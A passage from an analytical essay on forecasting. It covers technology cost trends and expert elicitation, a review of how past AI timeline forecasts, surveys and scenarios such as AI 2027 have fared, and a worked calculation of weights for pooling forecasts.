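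Farmer and Lafond tested this on 53 technologies, using 6,391 hindcasts of up to 20 years. The errors grew with the horizon roughly as predicted, but the squared errors were about twice as large. Shocks tend to persist from one year to the next, so they added a parameter θ for this correlation. The variance of the forecast error becomes

K²/(1 + θ²) × [−2θ + (1 + 2(m − 1)θ/m + θ²)(τ + τ²/m)].

A value of θ = 0.63 for all technologies matched the errors well at nearly every horizon. That value was chosen to fit those same errors, but a single number could easily have failed to fit twenty horizons at once.

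For solar modules, K is 0.15 and m is 33. From 2013, the formula gives these forecasts:

| Year | Median price per watt | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | $0.74 | $0.55 to $1.00 |
| 2018 | $0.50 | $0.20 to $1.25 |
| 2023 | $0.30 | $0.07 to $1.26 |
| 2030 | $0.15 | $0.02 to $1.13 |

The median forecast cost falls by four fifths, but there is about a 5% chance that modules will cost more in 2030 than in 2013. With θ = 0, that chance would be about 1%.

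Tsai and colleagues describe a similar check on computer processors. Researchers fitted Moore's law to transistor counts from 1970 to 2014, and the resulting forecast ranges contained every count in the 2014 to 2018 test data.

Farmer and Lafond's sample makes trends look more reliable than they are. They started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs were not clearly falling, including nuclear electricity, whose cost had risen. They needed the complete records to identify these 13, so someone forecasting partway through would not have known which technologies to leave out. Even among the remaining 53, progress at horizons beyond 11 years tended to be somewhat slower than the trend implied.

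### Formulas against experts

*Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng, Way and colleagues, 2021) tested expert forecasts alongside forecasts made from various past years with four versions of the two laws. It covered six energy technologies for which both expert forecasts and observed costs were available, and compared all the forecasts with costs in 2019. The horizon was at most ten years.

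The formulas' 90% ranges contained the 2019 cost much more often than the experts' ranges did. The formulas' medians were also closer to the observed cost for five of the six technologies, according to *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, a summary from the climate research centre CMCC.

Wider ranges catch more outcomes, so the first result alone wouldn't show that the formulas were better. The medians suggest that their advantage didn't come only from wider ranges. But the test covered only six technologies. If the two approaches were equally good and the technologies independent, the formulas would still do at least this well on medians 11% of the time. The technologies were not independent, since all six belong to the energy sector and the test ended in the same year for each. The team warned against concluding that formulas generally beat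 experts.

The evidence that experts' ranges are too narrow is stronger because it comes from more than this one test. Savage, Davis and colleagues (2021) note in *A strategy to improve expert technology forecasts* that retrospective reviews often find experts seriously overconfident, with too many outcomes falling outside their ranges. Most of the experts in Cooke's studies were also poorly calibrated.

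### When every forecast misses on the same side

For five of the six technologies, both the experts' and the formulas' medians were higher than the actual 2019 cost. No choice of weights in a linear pool could have corrected this, because if every source's median is too high, the pool's median is too high as well.

Meng and colleagues attribute the error mainly to structural change across the energy sector, driven by policies and by social and market forces. Onshore wind shows how both methods can miss such a change. Berkeley Lab's *Are We Underestimating the Potential for Wind Energy Cost Reductions* estimates that the learning rate averaged 35% to 46% over about five years, two to four times the long-term trend. Experts surveyed in 2015 had not expected such rapid progress, and a formula fitted to the long-term trend would not have predicted it either. Two doublings of production cut the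 cost by 64% at a learning rate of 40%, compared with 28% at a rate of 15%.

More recent comparisons also find that published cost projections for solar, wind and batteries were too high. In *Are we too pessimistic?*, Vatankhah Ghadim, Haas and colleagues compared projections with actual costs. pv magazine's *The future arrived early* (2025) reports that the sample contained 40 studies and 150 long-term scenarios, that about half of the projections for 2050 already matched current prices, and that some forecasts for the capital cost of large solar plants in 2050 were 30% above current prices.

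These projections come from many kinds of sources, so they can't be used to rank formulas against experts. They do show the danger of treating agreement in the literature as evidence of accuracy. *Clean technology cost projections* (2025), by largely the same team, compiles more than 33,000 records from 114 studies. The team excluded data points far from the mean unless regional or technological differences could explain them. That is a normal way to clean data, but if most projections are too high, an unusually low one may be the most accurate.

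Extending the past price trend would have predicted solar costs more accurately than many models of the whole energy system did. *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* reports that solar costs fell by about 15% a year from 2010 to 2020, compared with the 2.6% a year assumed in such models. Over ten years, that is a fall of 80% rather than 23%. Continuing the 10% yearly fall in module prices would have predicted a 65% fall, still too small but much closer.

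Lowering every cost forecast would be a mistake because the direction of the error depended on the technology. Farmer and Lafond mention that, for decades, forecasts of nuclear power costs in the United States were too low by a factor of about three.

### One learning rate, several curves

The formulas also require judgment about what counts as the same technology. Atouife and Jenkins (2026) demonstrate this in *The structure of technological learning* with electrolysers, which use electricity to split water into hydrogen and oxygen. The two main commercial types are alkaline and PEM (proton exchange membrane). About 22.6 GW of alkaline capacity existed by the end of 2024, but only 1.1 GW of PEM.

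If the two types learn from each other, PEM is at 23.7 GW on a shared learning curve. If they don't, it is at 1.1 GW on its own curve. Suppose the learning rate is 20% in both cases and a Western PEM stack, the core of the device, costs $600 per kilowatt. To reach $100, the cost has to fall to a sixth. That takes about eight doublings, which multiply cumulative capacity by roughly 261:

- On its own curve, PEM needs 1.1 × 261, or about 287 GW.
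- On the shared curve, the two types together need 23.7 × 261, or about 6,180 GW.

Using a separate curve instead of a shared one thus changes the required capacity by a factor of more than 20, even with the same learning rate. It also changes the cost forecast for a fixed amount of construction. If the world built another 100 GW, half of it PEM, the forecast stack cost would be about $350 on the shared curve and $175 on the separate one.

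The projected cost of PEM falls faster when the model counts less prior experience, because a small base doubles quickly. A forecaster who uses Wright's law for a new technology can therefore get a much lower cost just by defining the technology narrowly. Fitting the learning rate more precisely would not settle which learning structure to use. Atouife and Jenkins consider several defensible and recommend running more than one.

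The forecast cost of the surrounding plant and construction in the United States in 2030 differs by about $215 per kilowatt depending on whether American builders learn only from domestic projects or from projects worldwide.

Production is also hard to forecast. *Universality and predictability of technology diffusion* (Wagenvoort, Lafond and colleagues, 2026) developed and validated a forecasting method for technologies whose use follows an S-curve, growing slowly, then quickly, then levelling off. Its 90% range for the world's solar output in 2050 runs from 18 to 290 petawatt-hours a year. If cumulative production varied by the same factor of 16, or four doublings, and each doubling cut costs by 20%, the cost at the low end of production would be 2.4 times the cost at the high end.

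Pooling can help with this step. *Probabilistic projections of granular energy technology diffusion at subnational level* tested S-curve models on the spread of solar panels, heat pumps and battery-electric cars in Switzerland. A weighted combination of several models reduced the weaknesses of individual models, such as projecting saturation too early. The probabilistic projections had smaller errors than the deterministic ones.

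### Letting experts rate the design

A new technology has no cost record from which to estimate a learning rate, so forecasters usually ask experts to estimate its future cost. In a hybrid method, they ask the experts about the technology's design instead. Mueller, Steffen and Schmidt (2026) applied this method to geothermal power in *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies*.

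They first listed all 514 geothermal plants commissioned since 1950, with costs for 206 of them. Costs rose by about 20% with each doubling of global capacity (90% confidence interval 3% to 41%). Developers had used the best sites first, and what crews learned at one site often didn't apply to the next. In the United States, costs fell by about 18% per doubling of national capacity, while in New Zealand they rose by about 53%.

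The team then turned to two emerging designs. Enhanced systems fracture the rock artificially, and closed-loop systems circulate a fluid through sealed wells. Experts rated both designs, and conventional plants for comparison, on project complexity and on how much each plant needs customising. In earlier research, the costs of technologies with high scores on these two features had fallen slowly with experience. The ratings therefore indicate which past technologies each design resembles, and the cost records of those technologies indicate how fast its own costs might fall.

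| Design | Complexity | Need for customisation |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| Enhanced | 2.5 | 2.4 |
| Closed-loop | 2.4 | 2.2 |

Closed-loop plants need slightly less customisation, but both new designs are more complex. Mueller and colleagues conclude that neither is likely to bring rapid cost reductions worldwide, though costs could fall faster in places with uniform geology and an experienced oil and gas industry. The International Energy Agency had used expert elicitation to project cost reductions of up to 80% by 2035. Even at the 34% learning rate that Mueller and colleagues cite for solar panels, an 80% reduction would require almost a 15-fold increase in cumulative capacity. A new design with its own learning curve could achieve that increase from a small base, so this disagreement is partly the same problem as with electrolysers.

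Asking experts about something they observe in their work, as the hybrid method does, seems more promising than asking them for a price in 2035. However, the method replaces a cost forecast with an assumption that two design features predict learning well enough. Differences of 0.2 on a rating scale are weak evidence for choosing between learning rates, and nobody can check the geothermal forecasts until developers have built many more plants.

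### From a cost to a date

A cost trend gives an arrival date only if the forecaster knows what cost marks the milestone. Under Moore's law, the median wait until the cost reaches a level p* is

t = ln(p₀/p*) / |μ|.

Solar modules at $0.82 that get 10% cheaper every year should reach $0.30 after about ten years. Farmer and Lafond's error formula turns this into a probability for each year. Suppose a forecaster in 2013 wanted to know when modules would be cheap enough for some new use, but was unsure whether that meant $0.50, $0.30 or $0.10 per watt. These are the chances that the price is below each level in a given year:

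| Required price | 2018 | 2023 | 2030 | 2050 | Median year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.50 | 50% | 76% | 88% | 96% | 2018 |
| $0.30 | 14% | 50% | 75% | 93% | 2023 |
| $0.10 | 0% | 6% | 35% | 81% | 2034 |
| Equal-weight linear pool | 22% | 44% | 66% | 90% | 2025 |

(The chance that the price has *ever* been below the level by then is slightly higher, because it might dip and recover.)

The three medians span 16 years, even though every row uses the same trend. Cotra's biological anchors have the same structure but use computation instead of price. Studies of cost forecasts provide evidence about the trend, but not about the weights on the required levels.

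Published cost forecasts can produce dates in the same way. *From Sputnik to Starship* combines Wright's law with an assumed 13.3% yearly growth in payload to orbit, and projects that launching a kilogram will cost $1,600 at the end of this decade and $300 in 2040. If the cost falls by a constant percentage each year between those points, it would reach $1,000 around 2033 and $500 around 2037. Someone who thinks a new space industry needs one of these prices gets a date, but has to justify the price separately.

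Sometimes the price a technology must beat also changes. Farmer and Lafond consider a competitor that costs a third as much as solar in 2013 and stays at the same price on average. Solar has an even chance of being cheaper after (ln 3)/0.10 ≈ 11 years. By 2030 the chance is 72% if the competitor's price never changes, and 66% if it fluctuates as much as solar's.

As in computing, a wrong target causes a smaller error in the forecast date when the trend is fast, but fast trends are also noisier. Across the 53 technologies, K, the size of a typical yearly shock, was roughly 0.02 + 0.76|μ|. A typical shock therefore equals about 0.96 years of progress for a technology whose cost falls at a logarithmic rate of 0.10 a year, like solar modules, and 0.80 years for one with a rate of 0.50, like transistors. The advantage of fast-moving fields in forecasting dates thus seems to come more from the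 smaller effect of a wrong target than from steadier progress.

Cost formulas also need a product with a measurable cost. They can help forecast when solar panels will reach a given price, but not when the first commercial fusion plant will be built, because there are no earlier plants to provide cost data. For such a milestone, a forecaster has to use a related trend, such as the performance of experimental reactors, and estimate the performance a working plant would need.

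## How past forecasts of AI have turned out

People have published dates for human-level AI since the 1950s, but most of these forecasts are hard to score. Until human-level AI arrives, a forecast of its date can be proved too early but not too late, so counting failures makes forecasters look more optimistic than they may have been. Forecasts of a test score or a revenue figure on a fixed day can turn out too high or too low, so they are better evidence of bias, but nearly all of those scored so far date from 2022 or later.

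### Ninety-five dates and a misread column

*How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) is the best-known assessment of the older predictions. It used 257 statements two researchers had collected for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit. Ninety-five of these gave a timeline, and Armstrong reduced each to a single year, taking the midpoint if the forecaster had given a range.

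Predictions were often fifty years apart. Of the 62 predictions labelled "expert", 21 (34%) put AI 16 to 25 years ahead, and so did 13 of the other 33 (39%). Fifteen predictions had already failed, and these had put AI about as far ahead as the rest did. Armstrong and Sotala found no sign that expertise improved the predictions. They also tested a popular theory that forecasters expect AI around the time they die, but only 22% of the predictions they could check fell within five years of that date.

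The comparison of experts with non-experts rested on a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the published data had no column for expertise. Armstrong and Sotala had used the "expert authority" column, which recorded how somebody had reached a prediction, so an AI researcher who gave a technical argument counted as a non-expert. Ray Kurzweil, Hans Moravec and three others appeared in both groups. Sotala (2016), in a post also called *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, confirmed the error and blamed a misunderstanding about how he had coded the data.

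Armstrong then recounted the predictions by occupation. The last column below comes from AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, a cleaned version with 65 predictions, and gives the median year from which people thought human-level AI more likely than not:

| Group | 10–25 years ahead | Over 75 years ahead | Median, predictions since 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% | 2033 |
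| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% | 2051 |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% | 2030 |
| Others | 13% | 50% | 2101 |

The groups differ, though each median is based on 16 people or fewer. The table can't show which group is right. People who expect AGI soon are more likely to choose to work on it, so the 18-year gap between the two groups of researchers may reflect who enters the field more than what they learn there.

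The earliest forecasters were too optimistic. All six pre-1980 predictions in the cleaned dataset put AI less than 30 years away, so all six dates have passed. The median wait across the whole dataset is 30 years. If early and late forecasters had been equally optimistic, the chance of all six predictions falling below that median would be (1/2)⁶, or about 1.6%.

But those six people had chosen to make public statements. In 1973, Donald Michie polled an audience after a lecture. *Forecasting AI Progress: A Research Agenda* (Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues) lists this survey among the first attempts to forecast advanced AI. It covered about ten times as many people as the early public predictions, and most of them correctly thought that human-level AI would not arrive by 2014. Armstrong and Sotala's dataset counts the entire survey as one prediction.

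Later surveys show a similar pattern. AI Impacts compared several of them with public statements by similar people. About half of the surveys gave later dates than the statements, and the rest roughly agreed with them. The overall difference was on the order of a decade. Forecasters who collect expert opinion from interviews and essays will therefore tend to get earlier dates than those who use questionnaires.

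The headline dates in AI Impacts' surveys of researchers are still in the future, so their accuracy can't be checked yet. However, the median date was 12 years earlier in the 2023 survey than in the 2022 one. This suggests that progress between the surveys was faster than researchers had expected, though it doesn't prove that the first date was wrong.

### The 2022 tournament

The 2022 forecasting tournament on existential risk included many questions with short deadlines. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* scores the first 38 of its 172 questions. The 169 participants were superforecasters and experts in the various fields. These are the probabilities the two groups gave to what then happened in AI:

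| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions on long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters were further off on every question. Multiplying the probabilities in each column gives the experts a product about 65 times the superforecasters'. This ratio would measure how strongly the outcomes favour the experts if the four questions were independent, but all four depended on how quickly language models improved over the same three years. Treating them as a single observation reduces the ratio to the geometric mean of the four separate ratios, about 2.8.

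The experts expected faster technological progress than the superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, which made their forecasts more accurate in AI but less accurate in climate technology. The median expert expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, and the median superforecaster expected $4.50. It cost $7.50. For carbon dioxide captured from the air, the median expert expected 0.60 million tonnes a year and the median superforecaster 0.32 million, but the outcome was 0.01 million. The experts may have done better on AI because they understood it better, or because experts in any technology tend to be optimistic about it and AI happened to advance quickly.

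The two groups were almost equally accurate over all 38 questions. The best and worst groups of participants differed in accuracy by 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Taking the median of the forecasts improved accuracy far more, by roughly one standard deviation over the individuals.

Even the median forecast did not beat a simple algorithm that extended the current trend. That agrees with the studies of energy costs, where formulas mostly did better than experts. However, the comparison covers weapons and climate as well as AI. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes the algorithm's success partly to the number of questions about quantities that change slowly or unlikely events that didn't happen. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that the algorithm would have beaten the median on the AI questions alone.

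### One year ahead

About a year before the end of 2025, the AI Digest surveyed people on how far they expected AI to progress by then. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses the 421 responses. Most respondents worked or studied in AI, usually with five years of experience or less, and half expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030. This group was presumably especially likely to overestimate AI progress.

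| Question | Start | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems; human experts = 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (real software problems) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
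| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

AI scored above the median forecast on four of the five benchmarks, though only slightly on two of them. The organisers raised some of the starting scores several weeks after the survey opened, so some respondents had based their forecasts on lower ones. A few respondents also forecast RE-Bench scores above 1.82, the highest average its tasks allow.

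Epoch AI read the explanations that some respondents gave. On Cybench, the benchmark where forecasts were furthest off, many had not extended the existing trend, arguing instead that the test was hard or that companies would avoid publishing high scores. Extrapolation would have helped there, but it wasn't enough for revenue. Revenue grew 4.8-fold, while the fastest growth that many respondents assumed was a tripling. Their starting figure was also out of date, but even tripling the true figure of about $6.4 billion gives only $19.2 billion.

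The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its own risk ratings. The median probabilities were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for model autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear risks, and OpenAI raised all three. The average Brier penalty is (0.16 + 0.12 + 0.49)/3, or 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 for answering 50% each time. Three questions are too few to show much, but these forecasts were less accurate than the near-perfect one in the FrontierMath row.

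Ajeya Cotra, who built the biological anchors model, came third in the survey. She reviewed her own forecasts on the blog Planned Obsolescence and found that they had been somewhat too high for benchmarks and much too low for revenue.

### Trends tested on later data

The most successful early extrapolation came in 1995, when Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig plotted the ratings of the best chess programs since 1965 and extended the line. According to Gruetzemacher and colleagues, this correctly predicted that a program would overtake Garry Kasparov in 1997. The forecast used thirty years of data to look only two years ahead, and its target was a rating on the same scale as the data. Gruetzemacher and colleagues suggest that most other AI forecasts did badly because their targets were much vaguer. They also remember this forecast because it worked, and nobody has counted the similar extrapolations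 in old textbooks that failed.

The modern counterpart is METR's time horizon for coding tasks. In April 2026 the AI Futures Project reported that agentic coding had advanced faster than it expected over the previous three to five months. It cut its estimate of the horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to between 4 and 4.5. A doubling time of 5.5 months means 4.5-fold growth over a year, compared with 6.3-fold at 4.5 months and 8-fold at 4. A one-year forecast at the old rate would therefore reach 57% to 71% of the length implied by the new ones. Part of this apparent error comes from a change in measurement, because METR had also released a new version of its test on which the whole trend was steeper.

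A forecast can underestimate AI's progress on a benchmark and still overstate what AI can do at work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data that OpenAI and Google published in 2026 to argue that extrapolated time horizons greatly overstate the length of real research tasks that AI completes. At an 80% success rate, the time horizon for real work inside OpenAI grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend or *AI 2027* implied. Forecasting when research will be automated requires the time horizon for real work, but the published record of it covers only months.

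The computing trends in Cotra's biological anchors also had a mixed record, with most of the error in algorithmic progress.

### Grading *AI 2027*

The scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, made enough numerical predictions for its authors to compare it with what happened. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) gives each prediction a pace multiplier, where 1x means events kept up with the scenario and 0.5x means they moved half as fast. For example, the scenario had a company worth $500 billion in June 2025, two months after publication. OpenAI was worth that much in October, six months after publication, which would make the pace about a third.

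The overall figure was roughly 65%, but it depends on how the predictions are averaged. The 15 predictions taken individually have a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. Seven of them were about computing power, so the paper averaged within each category first to keep computing from dominating, and got 58% to 66%. This is a reasonable choice, since the main uncertainty was what a given amount of computing would achieve, but it shifts the result by as much as the difference between slightly late and clearly late.

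In August 2026 the project raised its estimate to roughly 70% to 90%. Some of the rise may come from dropping older predictions, including the scenario's benchmark scores for mid-2025. One of these, a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified, had been among the worst predictions, as the best model reached 74.5%.

The scenario's rapid phase begins around January 2027, 21 months after publication. At 65% of the scenario's pace, the same progress would take 21/0.65 ≈ 32 months, so the phase would begin in December 2027. It would begin in October 2027 at 70% and in March 2027 at 90%. These dates assume that a single pace applies to everything from valuations to coding and that it stays constant. The AI Futures Project did not fully accept that the pace would stay constant. It expected growth in computing and staff to slow, which moved its estimate of the start from late 2027 to mid-2028.

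The pace did not stay constant either. In early 2026, the speed-up that AI gives to AI research was one of the areas that lagged behind the *AI 2027* scenario, mainly because its authors had lowered their estimate of how large the speed-up was at the start. In November, Lifland and colleagues calculated from METR's estimate of progress at Anthropic that the speed-up was five months ahead of the scenario. That same month, Naam thought *AI 2027* was increasingly too fast. Both could be right, because Naam used figures from other companies and for a different quantity.

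Authors who grade their own forecasts also have a great deal of discretion, even when they are honest. These authors published their spreadsheet and gave themselves a mark below 1x, which is more than most forecasters do, but they chose which predictions to count and how to average them. METR's time horizon was moving at 1.04x the pace of one trajectory from their 2025 model and 0.66x the pace of the one they had originally displayed, which contained an error. Grading verbal predictions allows even more discretion. The scenario had coding agents taking instructions through the chat programs Slack and Teams, and the authors graded that passage "fairly accurate" while doubting that many people used agents that way.

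An outside reader's review, *Checking in on AI-2027*, judged the mid-2025 predictions to be about one month behind schedule. Outsiders also have discretion in grading, but they can limit it by stating in advance what evidence would change each verdict, as *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) does. That scorecard grades a 2024 essay that predicted AGI by 2027. It finds three predictions on track, one clearly wrong (that open-source models would fade) and four still undecided.

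The State of AI Report, an annual review that ends with about ten predictions for the next year, has the longest series of self-graded predictions. It counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses among 69 predictions made from 2018 to 2025. The hit rate is 48%, or 57% if each partial hit counts as half. This count doesn't include probabilities for the predictions, so it can't show whether the authors were overconfident or just chose bold predictions.

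### What a three-month contest can test

Forecasting contests avoid most of these problems by fixing the questions and the scoring beforehand. Metaculus runs a regular comparison between its professional forecasters and AI bots, and Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports these average scores for a team of bots. Zero would mean a tie, and negative numbers mean that the professionals won:

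| Season | Bots' score per question |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

The summer result has a p-value of 0.935, so it is no evidence of a real difference between the two teams, but it doesn't prove that they are equally good either. If the average score is roughly normally distributed, that p-value implies a standard error of about 3.2 points and a 95% range from a 6.5-point lead for the professionals to a 6-point lead for the bots. The large gap of 2025 has clearly gone, but either team could still be modestly ahead.

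In the contest, the team of the ten best bots scored −0.26, while a team of all 274 scored −12.08. Adding sources to a pool makes it worse if most of them are much weaker. Some of that gap may come from choosing the ten in hindsight, because in spring Metaculus picked them from that season's own leaderboard, where high rankings are partly due to luck.

None of this shows how either team would do over decades. Typical questions in the spring round were how many cars Tesla would deliver that quarter and whether OpenAI would file to sell shares by mid-March. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* makes the same objection, although the company has an interest because it sells human superforecasts. Accuracy also falls as the horizon grows. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* describes a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues, in which superforecasters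 looking 300 days ahead distinguished events that would happen from those that wouldn't as well as ordinary forecasters did at 60 days. That result can't be extrapolated to thirty years.

Two of the scored exercises looked for a link between short-term accuracy and long-term beliefs, and neither found one. In the 2022 tournament, the correlations between accuracy and estimates of various risks by 2100 were all close to zero. In the survey about 2025, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 forecast about as accurately as people who expected them later. The two groups' one-year forecasts need not differ much, because someone can expect benchmark scores to rise quickly and still think the benchmarks measure little of what matters.

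AI forecasters may eventually help, because their makers can give them only the data available at some past date and test their forecasts against what followed. Hindustan Times reports that start-ups already do this to improve their bots. But a language model's recent training text includes how the forecasts of 1990 turned out, so a fair test can only use events after its training data ends. Such a test again covers only months or a few years.

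### Which way the methods erred

Forecasts that depend on the same run of events are close to being one case, so the last column groups them by episode:

| Forecast | Error | Episode |
|---|---|---|
| Six public statements before 1980 | Too early | Early AI |
| Michie's 1973 survey | Majority right that AI would take over 40 years | Early AI |
| Russell and Norvig's chess trend | About right | Computer chess |
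| Cotra's projection of algorithmic progress, 2020 | Too slow | Language models |
| Superforecasters, four AI questions, 2022 | Too slow | Language models |
| Domain experts, the same four questions | Too slow, by less | Language models |
| Survey of 421 people about 2025 | Too slow on four of five benchmarks and on revenue | Language models |
| Time-horizon trend, early 2026 | Too slow on the benchmark, apparently too fast for real work | Language models |
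| *AI 2027*, as graded to August 2026 | Too fast on average | Language models |

The nine rows cover only about three independent cases, too few to rank the methods as the studies of energy costs could. The record is compatible with the ranking in those studies, since trend extrapolation was competitive in the tournament and would have helped on Cybench. But people who extrapolated revenue still forecast far too low, and nobody in these exercises scored trend extrapolation and expert forecasts separately on the same AI questions.

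From 2020 onwards, most methods underestimated how fast AI would improve on measured tasks, whether they relied on experts, generalists or trends. Pooling their forecasts would therefore have left most of the error in place. Moving every current forecast earlier to correct for this error would rely on evidence from a single period, and the same correction would have made the public predictions of the 1960s and 1970s less accurate.

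## From a track record to weights: a worked calculation

Among the studies that scored old forecasts, Mullins is the easiest to turn into weights, because it gives counts for every method and nearly every document. The calculation has six steps:

1. Choose a score, such as the share of forecasts that came true on time.
2. Choose the unit, which can be the single forecast or the document it came from.
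3. Turn the scores into weights, and shrink these towards equality.
4. Match each current forecast to one of the scored methods.
5. Pool the forecasts.
6. Go back and change each choice, to see which ones matter.

The first two forecasts in the example come from Epoch's 2023 review. Biological anchors, an explicit model, gave transformative AI a 47% chance by 2050, and the 2022 AI Impacts survey of researchers gave 40%.

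### Success is not the same as being right

In Mullins's data, 38% of the forecasts from models succeeded, compared with 16% of those from experts. The 38% is not the chance that a model like biological anchors is right.

Biological anchors dates from 2020 and has a median of 2052, so its horizon is 32 years. Mullins allowed an error of 30% of the horizon, so the forecast would succeed if transformative AI arrived between about 2042 and 2062. Linear interpolation between the model's published points puts the chance of that at only about 23%. Even if every probability in the model were exactly right, its median would be counted as a failure about three times in four.

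Two rival forecasts can also both succeed. The survey's median of 2059 gives it a window from about 2048 to 2070. An arrival in 2055 would count as a success for both forecasts, but the total-probability argument for the linear pool requires mutually exclusive cases.

Making weights proportional to success rates is therefore only a convention. It sensibly gives the better record more weight, but the weights depend only on the ratio between the success rates, not on how high they are. Rates of 76% and 32% would produce the same weights as 38% and 16%.

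### Two forecasts, seven sets of weights

The exact rates are 41 of 109 for models and 10 of 61 for expert sourcing. The weight on biological anchors is 0.376 / (0.376 + 0.164), or 0.70, which leaves 0.30 for the survey. The pooled probability for 2050 is

0.70 × 47% + 0.30 × 40% ≈ 45%.

Equal weights give 43.5%, so half a century of checked forecasts has moved the answer by a point and a half. Other scores and other conventions do little more:

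| Basis for the weights | Biological anchors | Survey | Pool for 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.50 | 0.50 | 43.5% |
| Success rate, shrunk halfway to equality | 0.60 | 0.40 | 44.2% |
| Share of predicted events that happened at all | 0.64 | 0.36 | 44.5% |
| Success rate | 0.70 | 0.30 | 44.9% |
| Inverse of the squared timing error | 0.75 | 0.25 | 45.2% |
| Odds of success | 0.75 | 0.25 | 45.3% |
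| Success rate minus the 21% for guessing | 1.00 | 0.00 | 47.0% |

Odds are better justified as weights than raw success rates. If the two forecasts succeed or fail independently, and exactly one succeeds, each forecast's chance of being that one is proportional to its odds of success. But the assumption that exactly one succeeds is doubtful here, because the forecasts' windows overlap and they could both succeed.

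In the last row, experts did worse than Mullins's guessing rate. A rule that gives weight only to methods that beat guessing would therefore give the survey no weight, which is risky because the result comes from one panel in 1964. The guessing rate also depends on the size of the window. Mullins calculated that it rises from 1.6% for the exact year to 60% for a window of 100% of the horizon.

None of these choices can matter much, because any weights would give a result between 40% and 47%. The pooling rule matters even less, since the geometric mean of odds with weights of 0.70 and 0.30 also gives about 45%.

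### A forecast with no category

The semi-informative priors forecast, which gave 11% by 2050, is a different matter. It relies on a base rate, and Mullins has no category for those, so the weight has to come from somewhere else. These are the results when the other two forecasts share the remaining weight in the ratio 0.70 to 0.30:

| Weight on the base-rate forecast | A reason for choosing it | Pool for 2050 |
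|---|---|---|
| 0 | It has no record | 45% |
| 0.20 | A modest allowance | 38% |
| 0.23 | Give it the experts' success rate | 37% |
| 0.33 | Give it the average weight | 34% |
| 0.41 | Call it a model, since it is a formula | 31% |
| 0.47 | Give it the success rate of quantitative trends | 29% |
| 0.50 | Split the weight evenly between inside and outside views | 28% |

Every reason in the middle column is defensible, but the pooled probabilities they lead to range from 28% to 45%. Each ten points of weight added to this forecast lowers the pooled probability by 3.4 points, so adding four points would cancel the gain from replacing equal weights with Mullins's. The geometric mean of odds is slightly more sensitive to this weight, giving 36% at 0.20 and 24% at 0.50.

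Other research does support base rates. Muehlhauser writes for Open Philanthropy that it is often best to start from an available base rate, a lesson he takes from Philip Tetlock's studies of forecasters. But starting from a base rate and adjusting it for the details of the case is different from averaging it with somebody else's finished forecast. A forecaster who follows the advice literally would treat the 11% as a prior and judge from the evidence how far AI progress since then should move it, which a table of success rates can't determine.

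### Counting documents instead of forecasts

The weights so far treat 109 forecasts from models as 109 separate tests. But they came from only five documents. Averaging the documents' success rates gives each document one vote:

| Method | Documents | Range of success rates | Average of documents | All forecasts together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 5 | 25–67% | 47% | 38% |
| Quantitative trends | 3 | 20–68% | 43% | 48% |
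| Qualitative trends | 1 | 41% | 41% | 41% |
| Scenarios | 3 | 25–38% | 32% | 30% |
| Expert sourcing | 1 | 17% | 17% | 16% |

(The first four columns leave out one document that mixed two methods, one with only a single forecast, and the single scenario forecast in the 1964 report.)

Models now rank first and quantitative trends second, the reverse of the order for single forecasts. The change comes mostly from two Club of Rome books, *Limits to Growth* and *Mankind at the Turning Point*, which each got two out of three forecasts right. Without them, the average for models drops to 34%.

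The weight on biological anchors changes little, from 0.74 with all five documents to 0.67 without the two small ones, so the pool stays at about 45%. But there is less reason to take any difference in weights seriously. Within a method, the documents' success rates have a standard deviation of about 18 percentage points. That variation alone would spread the methods' averages by about 14 points if all five methods were equally good, which is more than the actual spread of 12.

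The methods differ no more than one would expect from chance in which documents were sampled. A common way to choose the amount of shrinkage is to estimate how much the sources truly differ after subtracting the noise. Here that estimate is zero, so the weights become equal. With only thirteen documents, though, this can't show that the methods are equally good. The gap between models and experts has a p-value below 0.01 when each forecast counts as a separate test, and about 0.17 when each document does.

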